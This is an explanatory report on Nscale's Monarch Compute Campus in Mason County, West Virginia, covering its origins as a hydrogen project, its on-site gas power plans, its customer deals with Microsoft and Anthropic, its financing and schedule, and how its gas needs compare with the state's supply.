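# West Virginia as a Site for Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers with On-Site Power

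## What is the Monarch campus, and what does it mean to power a data center on site?

The Monarch Compute Campus is an AI data center complex under construction in Mason County, West Virginia, on the Ohio River about five and a half miles north of Point Pleasant. Its owner, the British company Nscale, plans to power it from a gas-fired plant on the same land, with no connection to the public grid when it opens. Nscale aims to have about 2 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity by the first half of 2028 and about 8 GW by 2031, according to *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, measuredai's account of the project's permit filings. So far the campus is mostly earthworks. In September 2026 the site manager said crews would soon start on the buildings (Jenkins, 2026, *Monarch Compute Campus to go vertical soon*).

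Nscale is a neocloud, a company that owns AI chips and rents access to them, as CoreWeave and Lambda do. In March 2026, Nscale agreed to buy the Monarch campus's original developer, American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), Mountain Media News reported. The deal included the campus. The state permits are in the name of a subsidiary, Monarch Cloud Campus, LLC.

West Virginia University's *Data Centers* defines a data center as a building that houses computers for storing and processing data. AI data centers differ from older ones mainly in how much electricity they use per square foot. Nscale plans to fill Monarch with Vera Rubin NVL72s, cabinets from the chipmaker Nvidia that each hold 72 AI chips. Each cabinet draws 180 to 220 kilowatts, roughly what 150 homes use on average, and measuredai estimates that the first phase would hold 6,000 to 7,500 cabinets.

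### The site

The land lies along West Virginia Route 62, near the community of Camp Conley and next to a residential subdivision. The river, which forms the state line with Ohio, is just to the west. Most of the site was farmland, and accounts of the project often call it a greenfield site, meaning land with nothing on it to reuse. But one of the three planned data center buildings would stand on the runway of the former Mason County Airport, according to Ross's *Point Pleasant data center*. The campus also includes the former Clements State Nursery, which the state stopped operating in 2021. A grove of American chestnut trees survives there, and the governor's office says it will move the trees in late 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Plans to Move Chestnut Grove* (2026), which draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media.

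For about three years before the AI campus took shape, Fidelis New Energy planned to build a hydrogen plant on the land, but it never did. Fidelis also proposed a wood-burning power plant, which a WVDEP notice lists at 5801 Ohio River Road, near Monarch's address at 5533. In April 2026, Nscale's subsidiary filed an application for a natural gas plant, though some news reports still describe the wood-burning plant as Monarch's likely power source.

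The best figure for the size of the whole Monarch campus is Nscale's current one, 2,250 acres, or about three and a half square miles. Marcellus Drilling News' *Huge New Data Center Coming to Mason County, WV* gave 2,380 acres in January 2026, when AIPCorp launched the project in its present form. The reduction may have a legal cause, since measuredai points out that 2,250 acres is the largest parcel West Virginia's data center law allows. The air permit application describes a site of about 1,100 acres, but it concerns only the first phase, which Nscale is building now. Those 1,100 acres are presumably what the first three buildings and their power plant require, with the rest of the campus held for expansion.

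### How much is a gigawatt?

A gigawatt is one thousand megawatts, or one billion watts. It measures the rate at which energy is produced or used. A plant that runs at one gigawatt for an hour produces one gigawatt-hour of energy.

The General James M. Gavin Power Plant, Ohio's largest coal-fired plant, is across the river from Mason County and produces 2.6 GW, enough for an estimated two million homes, according to the WKMS public radio report *As data center developers eye West Virginia, local communities feel overlooked*. Monarch's first power plant would be a little over four-fifths the size of Gavin. At 8 GW, the campus would have about three times Gavin's capacity, on a site that had no power plant. All the power plants in West Virginia together generate roughly 16 GW, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *Utility Scale Microgrid Coming to Mason County*.

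The 8 GW figure deserves much less weight than the 2 GW figure, mainly because the April application covers only the first phase. The figure has also changed; Marcellus Drilling News reported an eventual 10 GW in January 2026.

### Three capacity figures

Even for that first phase, reported sizes range from 1.3 GW to 2.16 GW. Most of these figures are correct, but they measure different things.

| Measure | First phase | How the figure arises |
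|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 2.16 GW | 864 gas engines, each driving a 2.5-megawatt generator |
| Peak site demand | about 1.8 GW | Three buildings with four wings each, at about 150 megawatts a wing |
| Computing capacity | 1.35 GW, later 1.38 GW | The power that Nscale offers to customers for running computers |

Computing capacity is the figure used in contracts. Nscale's *AI DATA CENTER*, an earlier version of the company's page on the project, gave it as 1.35 GW, the same amount as in a letter of intent that Microsoft signed in March 2026. The current version, *Monarch Compute Campus West Virginia*, gives 1.38 GW. In August, Kobie (2026) wrote in *Reports* that the AI developer Anthropic had reportedly agreed to take 460 MW, exactly a third of the current figure. This suggests, but does not prove, that the deal is for one of the three buildings.

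Demand at the site is higher than computing capacity because cooling and other equipment also use electricity. Almost all the power that goes into a chip becomes heat, which Monarch would remove with chilled water and large outdoor coolers. This cooling equipment has to work hardest on the hottest days. Transformers and power supplies lose some energy on the way to the chips, and pumps and lighting use a little more. At the peak, the site would need about 1.3 watts for every watt of computing capacity. The ratio should be lower over a whole year, since most hours are cooler than the hottest one. The figures for demand and computing capacity may also overlap somewhat, because measuredai treats the 1.35 GW as already including some of the power for cooling and distribution.

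The site needs more generating capacity than its peak demand, because engines break down and need servicing. Each wing of each building would have its own 72 engines, which together could produce 180 megawatts. Sixty of them could meet the wing's peak of 150 megawatts, leaving twelve in reserve. Across the whole site, the reserve would be 0.36 gigawatts, or about 17% of the installed capacity. An ordinary utility customer does not have to buy spare generators on this scale, because all the grid's customers share its spare plants.

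Expanding from the first phase's 2.16 GW of generating capacity to 8 GW would be a bit less than a fourfold increase. Nscale's page could make the expansion look sixfold because it lists the potential power capacity of "8GW+" next to the first phase's computing capacity of 1.38 GW.

A second project in the same county adds to the confusion because its published figure is also 2.16 GW. In September 2026 the state announced Project Tamarack, a data center that the developer Starwood Digital Ventures plans to build about 20 miles north of Monarch. Coyne (2026) reported in *New data center project coming to Mason County, W.Va* that, in Tamarack's case, 2.16 GW is the power the data center will require. Tamarack would therefore use more electricity than the first phase of Monarch.

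### How a data center usually gets its power

Tamarack is also an example of the usual approach, because Starwood plans to power it from the existing grid. The developer of such a project first asks the local utility for service, and the utility studies whether its lines, substations and power supply can carry the new load. They often can't when a customer needs hundreds of megawatts, so the project has to wait while the utility builds new equipment. These delays are common enough that West Virginia asks about them. According to the West Virginia Department of Commerce's *West Virginia Responsible Data Center Development Plan* (2026), developers seeking state certification for a large data center must disclose whether they have requested a utility power study and when the utility expects to deliver service.

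Once connected, the data center pays for electricity as other customers do. In West Virginia, the Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates utilities and their rates. The electricity comes from many power plants. An organization called PJM operates the grid and wholesale power market for West Virginia, Washington, D.C., and all or part of twelve other states, and it directs which plants run so that supply matches demand from moment to moment. If one plant fails, others make up the difference, and the data center's operators may never notice. The data center also has its own diesel generators, which sit idle unless the local line fails.

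A grid connection is dependable, but getting one can be slow. measuredai estimates that the wait is four to seven years where queues are long, and that an AI chip has a working life of about four years. If a company ordered its chips and its connection on the same day, the chips could be worn out or obsolete before the power arrived. AI developers are therefore willing to pay a good deal for electricity that comes sooner.

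### Behind the meter and off the grid

One way to get electricity sooner is to generate it on site. Engineers call this "behind-the-meter" power, after the meter that separates the utility's equipment from the customer's. A factory's own gas turbine and a house's solar panels are both examples. Most owners stay connected to the grid, which lets them buy electricity when their own supply falls short and often sell what they don't need.

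Monarch would go further, with its power plant and buildings forming a microgrid, a local network of generators and users that can run by itself. The microgrid would be islanded, meaning that no line connects it to the public grid. According to the application, the plant will be unable to sell electricity to the local utility. Developers and the trade press still call Monarch's power behind-the-meter, although the site would have no utility meter. Monarch might later connect to the grid to export a limited amount of power, according to measuredai.

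Without a grid connection, Nscale avoids the utility study and the queue, but it has to do the utility's work itself. It must secure the fuel, keep spare engines ready, and match supply to demand at every moment, with no outside backup if it fails. On a network the size of PJM's, one customer's swings in demand are small relative to the total, but an isolated system has to handle them in full. This is a particular problem for AI because thousands of chips working on one task tend to start and stop together, and the load can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. Nscale plans to use batteries to absorb these swings.

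Generating power on site also changes what regulators do. West Virginia's 2025 microgrid law exempts a certified microgrid from the PSC's authority over rates and from the usual requirement that the commission certify the need for a new plant. PJM does not direct the engines. The state Department of Environmental Protection (DEP, or WVDEP in its own notices), which issues air and water permits, has more to do. The air permit for an ordinary data center mostly concerns diesel generators that run for a few hours a year, but at Monarch the DEP is reviewing a power station that would run around the clock. Meadows (2026), in *West Virginia Deserves the Full Story on Data Centers*, noted at the start of December that the DEP's preliminary review found the plant could meet the air-quality rules. The DEP also enforces rules at the construction site, and in July 2026 WVDEP (2026) ordered Monarch Cloud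 Campus to repair its stormwater controls after muddy water ran into neighboring properties.

### A state with almost no data centers

Neighboring Virginia and Ohio have clusters of hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that companies such as Google and Amazon use. West Virginia had none before 2025 and still had none in operation in August 2026, when the West Virginia Department of Commerce described the state as "a clean slate".

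The state does have some smaller data centers, though probably not many. West Virginia University, citing a commercial directory, counts nine, in places that include Charleston, Morgantown, Point Pleasant and Parsons. Fewer than nine may be running, because the directory may include projects that have not been built yet. Point Pleasant is the nearest town to Monarch, and Parsons is in Tucker County, where another developer has proposed a large gas-powered data center.

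At least five large data centers were in development in West Virginia when WKMS surveyed them in 2026, and none had opened. State officials present the lack of an existing industry as an advantage because it lets them plan where the data centers go. It also means that neither they nor the people of Mason County can check developers' promises against an existing example in the state.

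## How did a hydrogen site become an AI campus, and who has agreed to use it?

Fidelis New Energy, a Houston energy developer, began Monarch as a hydrogen project in 2021 and relaunched it as a gas-powered AI campus in January 2026, seven weeks before Nscale agreed to buy it. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the whole first phase at the time of the sale, but reportedly withdrew that summer. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is the only customer known to have signed a contract, which covers about a third of the first phase's computing capacity.

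### The hydrogen plan

Fidelis announced its plans for Mason County in August 2023, with Jim Justice, then the governor, in attendance. One part was a hydrogen plant called the Mountaineer GigaSystem. The other was a 1 GW data center campus that would run on hydrogen, with a potential investment of $5 billion, according to Cleanview's *Monarch Compute Campus*. Fidelis called the data center campus the Monarch Cloud Campus, and the Nscale subsidiary that deals with state regulators still has that name. The data center was part of the plan from the start, but its fuel and scale later changed.

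Burning hydrogen releases no carbon dioxide, but manufacturers usually make it from natural gas in a process that does. A low-carbon hydrogen plant therefore has to capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground, and the 2023 plan included such storage. A data center near gas pipelines can instead burn natural gas directly, which avoids the energy lost in making hydrogen and the cost of the capture equipment.

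Justice, now a US senator, has claimed some credit for the AI campus. In a statement on AIPCorp's investment, his office described it as a result of the economic development effort that brought Fidelis to the state in 2023. It is unclear how much state money came with that effort. The statement mentions no grant or loan, and neither do the announcements that AIPCorp and Nscale made when the campus changed hands.

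Before the relaunch, a Fidelis affiliate also applied to build the wood-burning (biomass) power plant, which would have stood near the hydrogen plant and captured its own carbon dioxide. Tony reported in *DEP OKs data center-linked Mason County biomass site permit despite heavy opposition* that the DEP granted the plant an air permit despite objections from residents and environmental groups. The affiliate had removed information about the biomass operations from the public version of its application. It did not name the operations that would use the electricity, but it specified that the power was not for sale. Fidelis was thus already planning a private power plant for a private user, the same arrangement Monarch has now with a different fuel.

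### AIPCorp and the sale to Nscale

Fidelis and 8090 Industries, an investment firm, launched AIPCorp on January 28, 2026, with financial backing from LuminArx Capital Management. The plan was now for 8 GW of natural gas generating capacity, and the launch announcement did not mention hydrogen or carbon storage, according to Cleanview. In March, however, Nscale said it was pursuing carbon storage to offset the campus's emissions.

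On the day of the launch, AIPCorp ordered 2 GW of gas engines from Caterpillar, though it had not announced a customer for the computers they would power. Data Center Frontier's *Nscale Expands AI Factory Strategy With Power, Platform, and Scale* (2026) argued that named equipment with delivery dates brought Monarch closer to being buildable than the many AI campuses that consist of land, renderings and hopes of a grid connection.

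AIPCorp announced its sale to Nscale on March 16, and Nscale announced it the next day during an Nvidia conference. Nscale came out of Arkon Energy, an Australian business with roots in cryptocurrency mining, in 2024. It acquired the site, the state's certification of the microgrid, the gas supply plans and a team that knew how to develop power plants. According to Nscale (2026), all the staff of AIPCorp and Fidelis moved to Nscale and now form a power division in Houston, led by Daniel Shapiro, AIPCorp's co-founder and chief executive. The people who planned the hydrogen project are still in charge of Monarch's power supply.

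The announcements described a signed agreement but gave no price, and The Information still treated the deal as incomplete that week. Nscale seems to have taken control soon afterwards, since its subsidiary applied for the air permit in April.

8090 Industries was on both sides of the sale. It had co-founded AIPCorp, according to AIPCorp's *American Intelligence & Power Corporation Signs Agreement to be Acquired by Nscale* (2026). It had also just led a $2 billion investment in Nscale with Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment group, according to 金融界's *AI“新云”运营商Nscale(NSCL.US)冲刺美股IPO* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. This is not improper in itself, and investors often introduce their companies to each other. But it makes the purchase weaker evidence that the site is a good one, because Nscale was not an outsider choosing Monarch over competing sites.

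### Microsoft's letter of intent

Nscale announced its first customer, Microsoft, along with the purchase. Under a letter of intent, Nscale would provide Microsoft with up to 1.35 GW of computing capacity, all that it then planned for the first phase (Nscale, 2026). Nscale would deliver Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 systems in several batches from late 2027. The plan called for about 430,000 Nvidia chips, according to Data Centre Review's *Anthropic reportedly behind Nscale’s $45bn AI compute contract*.

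The two companies planned to combine a multiyear computing services contract with a long-term lease of the data center. Under a services contract, the customer usually pays to use chips the provider owns, while under a lease the customer rents the building with its power and cooling and can decide what to put in it. Chips become obsolete within a few years, but a building and its power plant can last for decades, so a long lease would have given Nscale income from the campus after the first chips became obsolete.

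None of this obliged Microsoft to go ahead. measuredai called the letter non-binding and warned that the whole first phase depended on one customer. Jon Tinter, the Microsoft executive quoted in the March announcement, said the company used a mix of its own data centers, leased ones and "strategic collaborations". He called Monarch an important step but did not commit to any amount of money or capacity.

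The letter never became a contract. Data Centre Review says Bloomberg reported in August that Microsoft had withdrawn earlier in the summer. Some descriptions of the project are out of date on this point, including Cleanview's, which lists Microsoft as the end customer.

Microsoft has since pulled back from Nscale in two other places. In October it reportedly gave up its role as the main customer of a planned data center in Essex, England, where the grid connection was late (Dina, 2026, *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*). A November report said it would not use an option to rent more capacity in Texas (Lee, 2026, *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*). Monarch does not need a grid connection, so a late one cannot explain the decision there.

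Microsoft seems to have become wary of adding to its commitments to Nscale, but it remains one of the company's two largest customers. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports, from Nscale's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that Microsoft's and Anthropic's contracts were together worth up to $88.4 billion in September. Anthropic's share is $44.6 billion, which leaves nearly $44 billion for Microsoft at other sites.

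### Anthropic takes the first building

News came on August 26 that a replacement, Anthropic, had agreed to rent about 460 megawatts of computing capacity at Monarch for six years, at about $45 billion in total, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. Aker, which owns a large stake in Nscale, confirmed in a regulatory notice that the contract existed, but the customer's name initially came from an unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. Nscale named Anthropic in a September filing and put the contract's value at up to $44.6 billion. In October, Anthropic described extensive commitments to Nscale in the prospectus for its planned share sale, according to Resvoll (2026), *Anthropic letter på sløret om Nscale-avtale*.

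Anthropic's capacity comes from the same first phase that Microsoft had reserved, so adding the two deals together would count the same capacity twice. Anthropic will reportedly take the first of the three planned buildings, with the same generation of Nvidia chips and the same late-2027 delivery date as in Microsoft's deal. The first phase is no larger than it was in March, and about 0.92 GW of its planned 1.38 GW of computing capacity has no announced customer.

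A second agreement may fill some of that gap. In October, DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* relayed a report that the two companies were negotiating again. If its terms were like the first deal's, it would take up roughly one more building, but it could be for a different site.

Nscale does not seem to have signed the second deal by mid-November. Its signed contracts, including those already in operation, were worth $103.4 billion at the end of August. *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026) reports a total of $105.8 billion from an amended prospectus on November 12. A new $45 billion contract would have raised the total by far more than $2.4 billion.

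Anthropic has good reason to want the capacity, because demand for Claude rose so much earlier in 2026 that the company had to tighten usage limits on some of its services. But it also has other suppliers, and The Next Web lists a $50 billion deal with Fluidstack and a $45 billion deal with SpaceX, both signed within about a year. If Monarch is late, Anthropic can use these and any other capacity it has bought. Nscale is in a weaker position, because the Anthropic contract makes up about 42% of the total value of Nscale's signed contracts.

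### What the first phase would cost

In June 2026, Nscale's web page on Monarch listed a planned investment of "more than $20 billion". The page now lists more than $69 billion for almost the same computing capacity. Planning documents put the cost at about $71 billion, according to The Next Web.

The most likely reason for the jump is that the earlier figure left out the chips, which account for $47 billion of the $71 billion. The remaining $24 billion would pay for the buildings, the power plant and everything else, which is consistent with the earlier "more than $20 billion". Nscale has not publicly explained the change, so part of it could also be a real increase in cost.

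About two-thirds of the investment in Monarch would buy computing equipment that Nvidia designs and factories elsewhere make. That share matters when judging other figures about the campus or comparing it with a factory or conventional power station of the same price.

### Who carries the risk

Nscale has to build the campus before Anthropic can use it, so the risk of delays and cost overruns falls first on Nscale, its shareholders and its lenders. Anthropic might be able to end the contract if funding or construction falls behind schedule, according to 东方财富网's *Nscale被曝推迟IPO至明年* (2026), a Chinese report from December. Nscale also carries the risk that the other two buildings stay empty.

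Anthropic takes on a different risk. It has agreed to rent the chips for six years, about two years longer than their likely working life. Unless the contract provides for replacements, Anthropic may spend the last two years paying for computers that are well behind the best available. When the six years end, Nscale will own a power plant, a building and a large number of old chips, and will need Anthropic to renew or a new customer to replace it.

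If Anthropic pays the full $44.6 billion under the contract, Nscale will receive about $7.4 billion a year from this one building. That is about eighteen times what the whole company brings in now. Nscale expects revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of 2026, or about $410 million at a yearly rate, and a loss of $1.69 billion for the same nine months.

Nscale's other contracts are also mostly for future services. Only about $6.4 billion of the $105.8 billion it had signed by November was for services already in operation. The Next Web had criticized this measure in August because it counts a contract in full as soon as both sides sign. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* made the same criticism in September. Some investors were evidently less worried, since they valued the company at $14.6 billion in March, when Monarch had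 only a letter of intent.

### How Nscale plans to pay

Nscale needs at least $30 billion more in debt and equity to finish the part of the campus meant for Anthropic. In September it acknowledged that no one had yet committed financing for the Anthropic agreements, according to Rijo.

That $30 billion is more than a third of the first phase's estimated cost, although Anthropic is taking a third of the capacity. The figure may include roads, gas connections and site preparation that all three buildings will share, and it may also include financing costs. Anthropic's payments would exceed the $30 billion by at most $14.6 billion over six years, and Nscale would have to pay for gas, staff, maintenance and interest out of that. At an illustrative interest rate of 8%, interest on a $30 billion debt would be $2.4 billion in the first year. Nscale's profit may depend on what it can earn from the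 building and power plant after the first contract ends.

The company has raised a good deal of money in 2026, but much of it is for other sites. On August 31 Nscale (2026) announced about $3 billion in loans for its sites in Ward County, Texas, and Madison, North Carolina. It can draw on the loans in stages, mainly to install chips and networking equipment. Both received investment-grade credit ratings, which suggests that lenders will trust a young company when they like the individual project. Nscale would probably like a similar loan for Monarch, but these two together come to a tenth of what the Anthropic building requires.

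In September Nscale also arranged more than $3 billion of convertible financing, which investors can exchange for shares. Nvidia committed $2 billion of it. Nvidia already owns shares in Nscale and designs the chips Nscale will buy, so some of this money will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Nvidia has no obligation to put Nscale ahead of other customers if chips are scarce. It is also uncertain how long Nvidia's support will last. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on the day Nscale filed its amended prospectus, and investors expect Nvidia to make fewer such deals, as Dina noted.

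Nscale's total debt rose from $137.4 million at the end of June to $5.5 billion at the end of September.

Nscale (2026) also announced on September 18 that it had filed for an initial public offering and planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange. It reportedly hoped to raise up to $3 billion. The prospectus left out the price and number of shares, and it described the use of the money only in general terms, so none of it is reserved for Monarch. Even if Nscale spent all $3 billion on Monarch, it would still need at least $27 billion from other sources. A successful offering might help more by reassuring lenders than by providing money directly.

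How much investors think those shares are worth depends heavily on Monarch. Reported valuations of Nscale range from $16 billion to $35 billion. Collins (2026), in *What the Price Believes*, estimated that Nscale would be worth $16 billion if it delivered on its existing contracts, and argued that investors who pay more are assuming it can fill and finance Monarch.

In early December, news reports said that Nscale had put off the offering until 2027 and was considering the first quarter, most likely March. 东方财富网's *英国AI云服务商Nscale将IPO推迟至2027年* (2026) attributed the delay to changing investor confidence in AI infrastructure and to construction problems at Nscale's sites in Britain, Norway and elsewhere. None of the reported reasons was specific to West Virginia, but the delay leaves Nscale less time to raise the money for Monarch before Anthropic expects its computers.

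### Schedule and construction

Nscale and AIPCorp have given several schedules for the first phase, some of which conflict. Shapiro gave the most optimistic one in an April interview for *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027* (Ross, 2026).

| Announced in 2026 | Schedule | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | Caterpillar delivers the engines from September 2026 to August 2027 | Cleanview |
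| March | First computing capacity in late 2027, and 2 GW of generating capacity by the first half of 2028 | Nscale |
| April | Construction finished by the end of 2026, and the first phase in operation in early 2027 with about 2 GW of generating capacity | Ross |
| August | Capacity available to Anthropic in late 2027 | Data Centre Review |
| September | Work on the buildings to begin soon | Jenkins |

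The April schedule was never realistic. Nscale could not have had 2 GW of engines running in early 2027 if Caterpillar was going to deliver the last of them in August. If the deliveries were evenly spread, only about a third of the engines would have arrived by the end of 2026. The Vera Rubin computers were also not due until late 2027. Shapiro may have meant the first few engines, but the article describes the whole first phase. The March schedule fits the engine order and the Anthropic contract much better, so it is the right one for judging Nscale's progress.

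The late 2027 date applies only to part of the first phase. Anthropic's building would have 288 of the 864 engines, and Caterpillar would deliver that many in four months at an even pace. If deliveries began on time, all the engines for the first building would be on site around the end of 2026, so engine supply should not delay Anthropic's computers. Nscale also needs a finished building, a gas supply, an air permit and the money to buy the chips, and any of these could take longer.

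The later phases are much less certain. Nscale aims to finish them by 2031, but Shapiro told Ross in April that there was no timeline for starting the second phase. No customer has publicly agreed to use it.

Site preparation began in April 2026, and Cleanview confirmed from satellite images that crews were clearing the land. No work had begun on the data center buildings or the generating equipment when Cleanview compiled its profile. In late September, more than five months after Shapiro said construction was weeks away, crews were still doing civil work, which includes jobs such as grading and drainage, according to Jenkins. Nscale now describes the first phase as "currently under construction", which is true of the site but doesn't mean that the data center buildings are going up.

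As of early December, there appeared to be no public confirmation that any engines had arrived or that the first building had started going up. To meet its date for Anthropic, Nscale has about a year to put up that building, install the power supply and fill the halls with chips. It has not yet raised the money to buy the chips.

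## Does West Virginia have the fuel for plants of this size?

West Virginia produces much more natural gas than Monarch's first phase would need. At peak demand, the first phase would burn about 0.35 billion cubic feet a day, roughly 4% of the state's output, and the full 8 GW campus would burn about 15%. Getting the gas to the site is harder because it depends on a new 30-mile pipeline. Nscale has not publicly named a supplier.

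### What the state produces

Most of the gas comes from the Marcellus and Utica shales, two rock layers deep under Appalachia. Gas barely moves through shale, so for a long time drillers could get little of it out. They now bore sideways through the rock and crack it with high-pressure water. As a result, production from the state's wells rose from 265 billion cubic feet in 2010 to 3,600 billion in 2025, according to *West Virginia Natural Gas Gross Withdrawals* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

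The 2025 figure equals 9.9 billion cubic feet a day, but it includes propane and other substances that processors remove before the gas enters a long-distance pipeline. Monarch's engines would burn the dry gas that remains. West Virginia produced about 8.5 billion cubic feet of dry gas a day in 2024, according to EIA's *West Virginia Dry Natural Gas Production* (2026). Appalachia as a whole produced 36.6 billion cubic feet of gas a day in 2025, which was 31% of the US total and more than any other region, according to EIA data reported in Marcellus Drilling News' *M-U the #1 Gas-Producing Play in 2025; But Permian is Catching Up* (2026).

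West Virginia is also the second-largest coal producer among the states, after Wyoming. It mined 79.8 million short tons in 2024, about 16% of the national total, according to EIA's *Weekly Coal Production*. That was down from 95.5 million in 2018.

Coal produced 89.8% of the electricity generated in West Virginia in 2025, gas 5.7% and wind 3.9%, according to PJM's *2025 West Virginia State Infrastructure Report* (2026). Most of the gas from the boom has therefore gone to customers elsewhere. If Monarch's first phase ran at its peak demand of 1.8 GW all year, it would generate about five times as much electricity from gas as all the state's existing plants do.

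West Virginia also exports electricity. It generated 50.6 million megawatt-hours in 2024, and customers in the state bought 33.0 million, according to EIA's *West Virginia Electricity Profile 2024* (2025). EIA estimates a state's net exports by subtracting in-state sales, the power that generators use themselves, and line losses from total generation, according to its *Virginia was the top net electricity recipient of any state in 2023* (2024). With losses of about 5%, West Virginia's net exports come to roughly 15 million megawatt-hours, or 30% of what it generates. Customers in other states already buy this surplus, which is about as much as Monarch's first phase would use in a year at peak demand.

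### Why Appalachian gas is cheap

The national benchmark for gas prices is Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. On October 7, 2026, gas there cost $3.155 per million British thermal units (Btu), the energy in roughly a thousand cubic feet of gas. Appalachian gas cost 88.5 cents, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Too Much Gas, Too Little Pipe* (2026).

The newsletter, which favors more drilling, blames the price gap on a shortage of pipelines, which is surely the main reason. Appalachia produces more gas than it uses, so the rest has to leave by pipeline. While the pipelines have room, the gap should be close to the cost of transport, because traders can profit from any larger gap by shipping more gas. Once the pipelines are full, producers without space on them have to compete for local buyers, and the local price falls until someone buys the extra gas, stores it or stops producing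 it.

October was an extreme case, though. The Cove Point export terminal in Maryland closed for annual maintenance in late September, just as cool weather reduced the use of air conditioning (Marcellus Drilling News, *M-U Spot Gas Hits 2-Year Low as Cove Point Goes Dark*, 2026). In March the discount had been only about 18 cents, according to a market roundup by Energy Central (2026). The owner of a power plant that will run for decades can expect some discount but would be unwise to count on gas at a dollar.

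New pipelines have not yet closed the gap. The Mountain Valley Pipeline opened in 2024 and can carry 2 billion cubic feet a day out of the region, according to Tate's *Natural Gas Production Flat In 2024, Data Shows*. Two years later the gap was more than $2. Companies are planning more pipelines, and Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio Ranks No. 3 for New Gas Pipelines* (2026) counted 20 projects in Pennsylvania, Ohio and West Virginia on an environmental group's national list.

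Some producers seem less interested in long-distance pipelines than they used to be. The research firm East Daley Analytics found that Appalachian drillers were deliberately letting contracts for pipeline space lapse, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Analyst* (2026). One likely reason is that they expect to sell more gas to power plants and data centers near the wells. Marcellus Drilling News' *Shale Insight* (2026) reported that Expand Energy, the country's largest gas producer, expects other regions to supply most of the new gas for Gulf Coast export terminals.

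It would take many data centers to change the regional gas price. Monarch's first phase would use about 1% of Appalachia's output, and nearly six plants of that size would use as much gas as the Mountain Valley Pipeline can carry. The region's gas is attracting others, including a Pennsylvania data center that, according to S&P Global, is expected to need about 0.1 billion cubic feet a day within three to five years. If enough of them open, the price will rise.

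Drillers could produce more, but they may not want to. Marcellus Drilling News' *Will Higher NatGas Demand and New Pipes Spur More M-U Production?* (2026) noted that Appalachian output has stayed between about 33 and 36 billion cubic feet a day since 2020 because companies have put paying off debt and rewarding shareholders ahead of growth. Production from shale wells also declines quickly, so drillers have to keep adding wells just to hold total output steady.

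West Virginia has cheap gas, but its hourly wholesale electricity prices in 2025 were in line with the average across PJM's territory, according to PJM. This is because the grid lets buyers elsewhere compete for the same power. A data center that wants to benefit directly from the gas discount therefore has a reason to burn the gas itself.

### How much gas Monarch would burn

The first phase's peak demand is 1.8 GW. Over 24 hours, that comes to 43.2 million kilowatt-hours of electricity.

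A reasonable assumption for the heat rate of large gas engines, the fuel energy needed to make one kilowatt-hour, is 8,400 Btu, which means that about 41% of the fuel's energy becomes electricity. Multiplying the heat rate by the daily electricity output gives 363 billion Btu a day. A cubic foot of pipeline gas holds about 1,037 Btu, so the engines would burn 0.35 billion cubic feet a day. This is in the middle of measuredai's estimate of 0.3 to 0.4 billion for a plant of about 2 GW. Actual use would average somewhat less, because the site would not always be at peak demand.

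If the later phases keep the same share of engines in reserve as the first, the full 8 GW campus would have a peak demand of about 6.7 GW and burn 1.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day. The table compares both amounts with regional production and with the Mountaineer XPress, the interstate pipeline that would probably supply the site.

| | First phase | Full campus |
|---|---|---|
| Gas burned per day at peak demand | 0.35 billion cubic feet | 1.3 billion cubic feet |
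| Share of West Virginia's dry gas output (8.5 billion, 2024) | 4% | 15% |
| Share of Appalachian output (36.6 billion, 2025) | 1% | 4% |
| Share of Mountaineer XPress capacity (2.66 billion) | 13% | 49% |

The first phase should not strain the state's gas production. West Virginia's wells produced about 0.5 billion cubic feet a day more in 2025 than in 2024, and that increase alone exceeds what the first phase would need. The full campus would need much more gas, equal to half the capacity of a major interstate pipeline.

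In mid-October, gas cost $1.055 per million Btu at Texas Eastern M-2, the main price point for West Virginia and its neighbors, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *World Pays $29 for Natgas, Henry Hub $3, Appalachia $1. Here's Why* (2026). At that price, a year's fuel for the first phase would cost about $140 million before transport. At the Henry Hub price of $3.155, it would cost about $420 million, or $280 million more.

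A saving of $280 million a year matters less to Nscale than it would to an ordinary power company, because Nscale expects about $7.4 billion a year from Anthropic for one building. Even at the Henry Hub price, that building's share of the fuel would cost about $140 million a year, less than 2% of the revenue. A few months' delay would cost Nscale more than years of expensive gas, so a dependable, on-time supply is worth more to it than a low price.

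### The Prosperity Line

Hope Gas, a utility based in Morgantown with about 140,000 customers, plans to bring the gas to Monarch through a new pipeline called the Prosperity Line. It announced the project in March 2026 with Governor Patrick Morrisey. The first phase is a $250 million, 24-inch line about 30 miles long. Hope Gas planned to start construction in April and finish by the end of 2026.

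The route runs north from Putnam County to the plant, along Route 62, the Ohio River and a railroad, according to measuredai. Hope Gas will invest in the line and operate it, although Nscale's subsidiary applied for the construction permit. Besides Monarch, Hope Gas intends to serve projects by the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, and it plans to extend service to homes and businesses after the main line is finished.

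The schedule was ambitious. Marcellus Drilling News' *WV DEP Reviews Gas Pipe Permits for Data Center in Mason County* (2026) reported that the DEP was still reviewing the permit in mid-June, two months after the planned start. Disputes with landowners could cause further delay. Hope Gas has attempted a similar project only once before, the Morgantown Connector, which is also about 30 miles long but narrower. The state approved it in January 2024, and the company expected to have it ready for the winter of 2025, according to Hope Gas' *Expanding Energy Access*. If the new pipeline also took nearly two years after approval, that would be a problem for Monarch, but a delay of a few months might not be, since Anthropic's computers are not due until late 2027.

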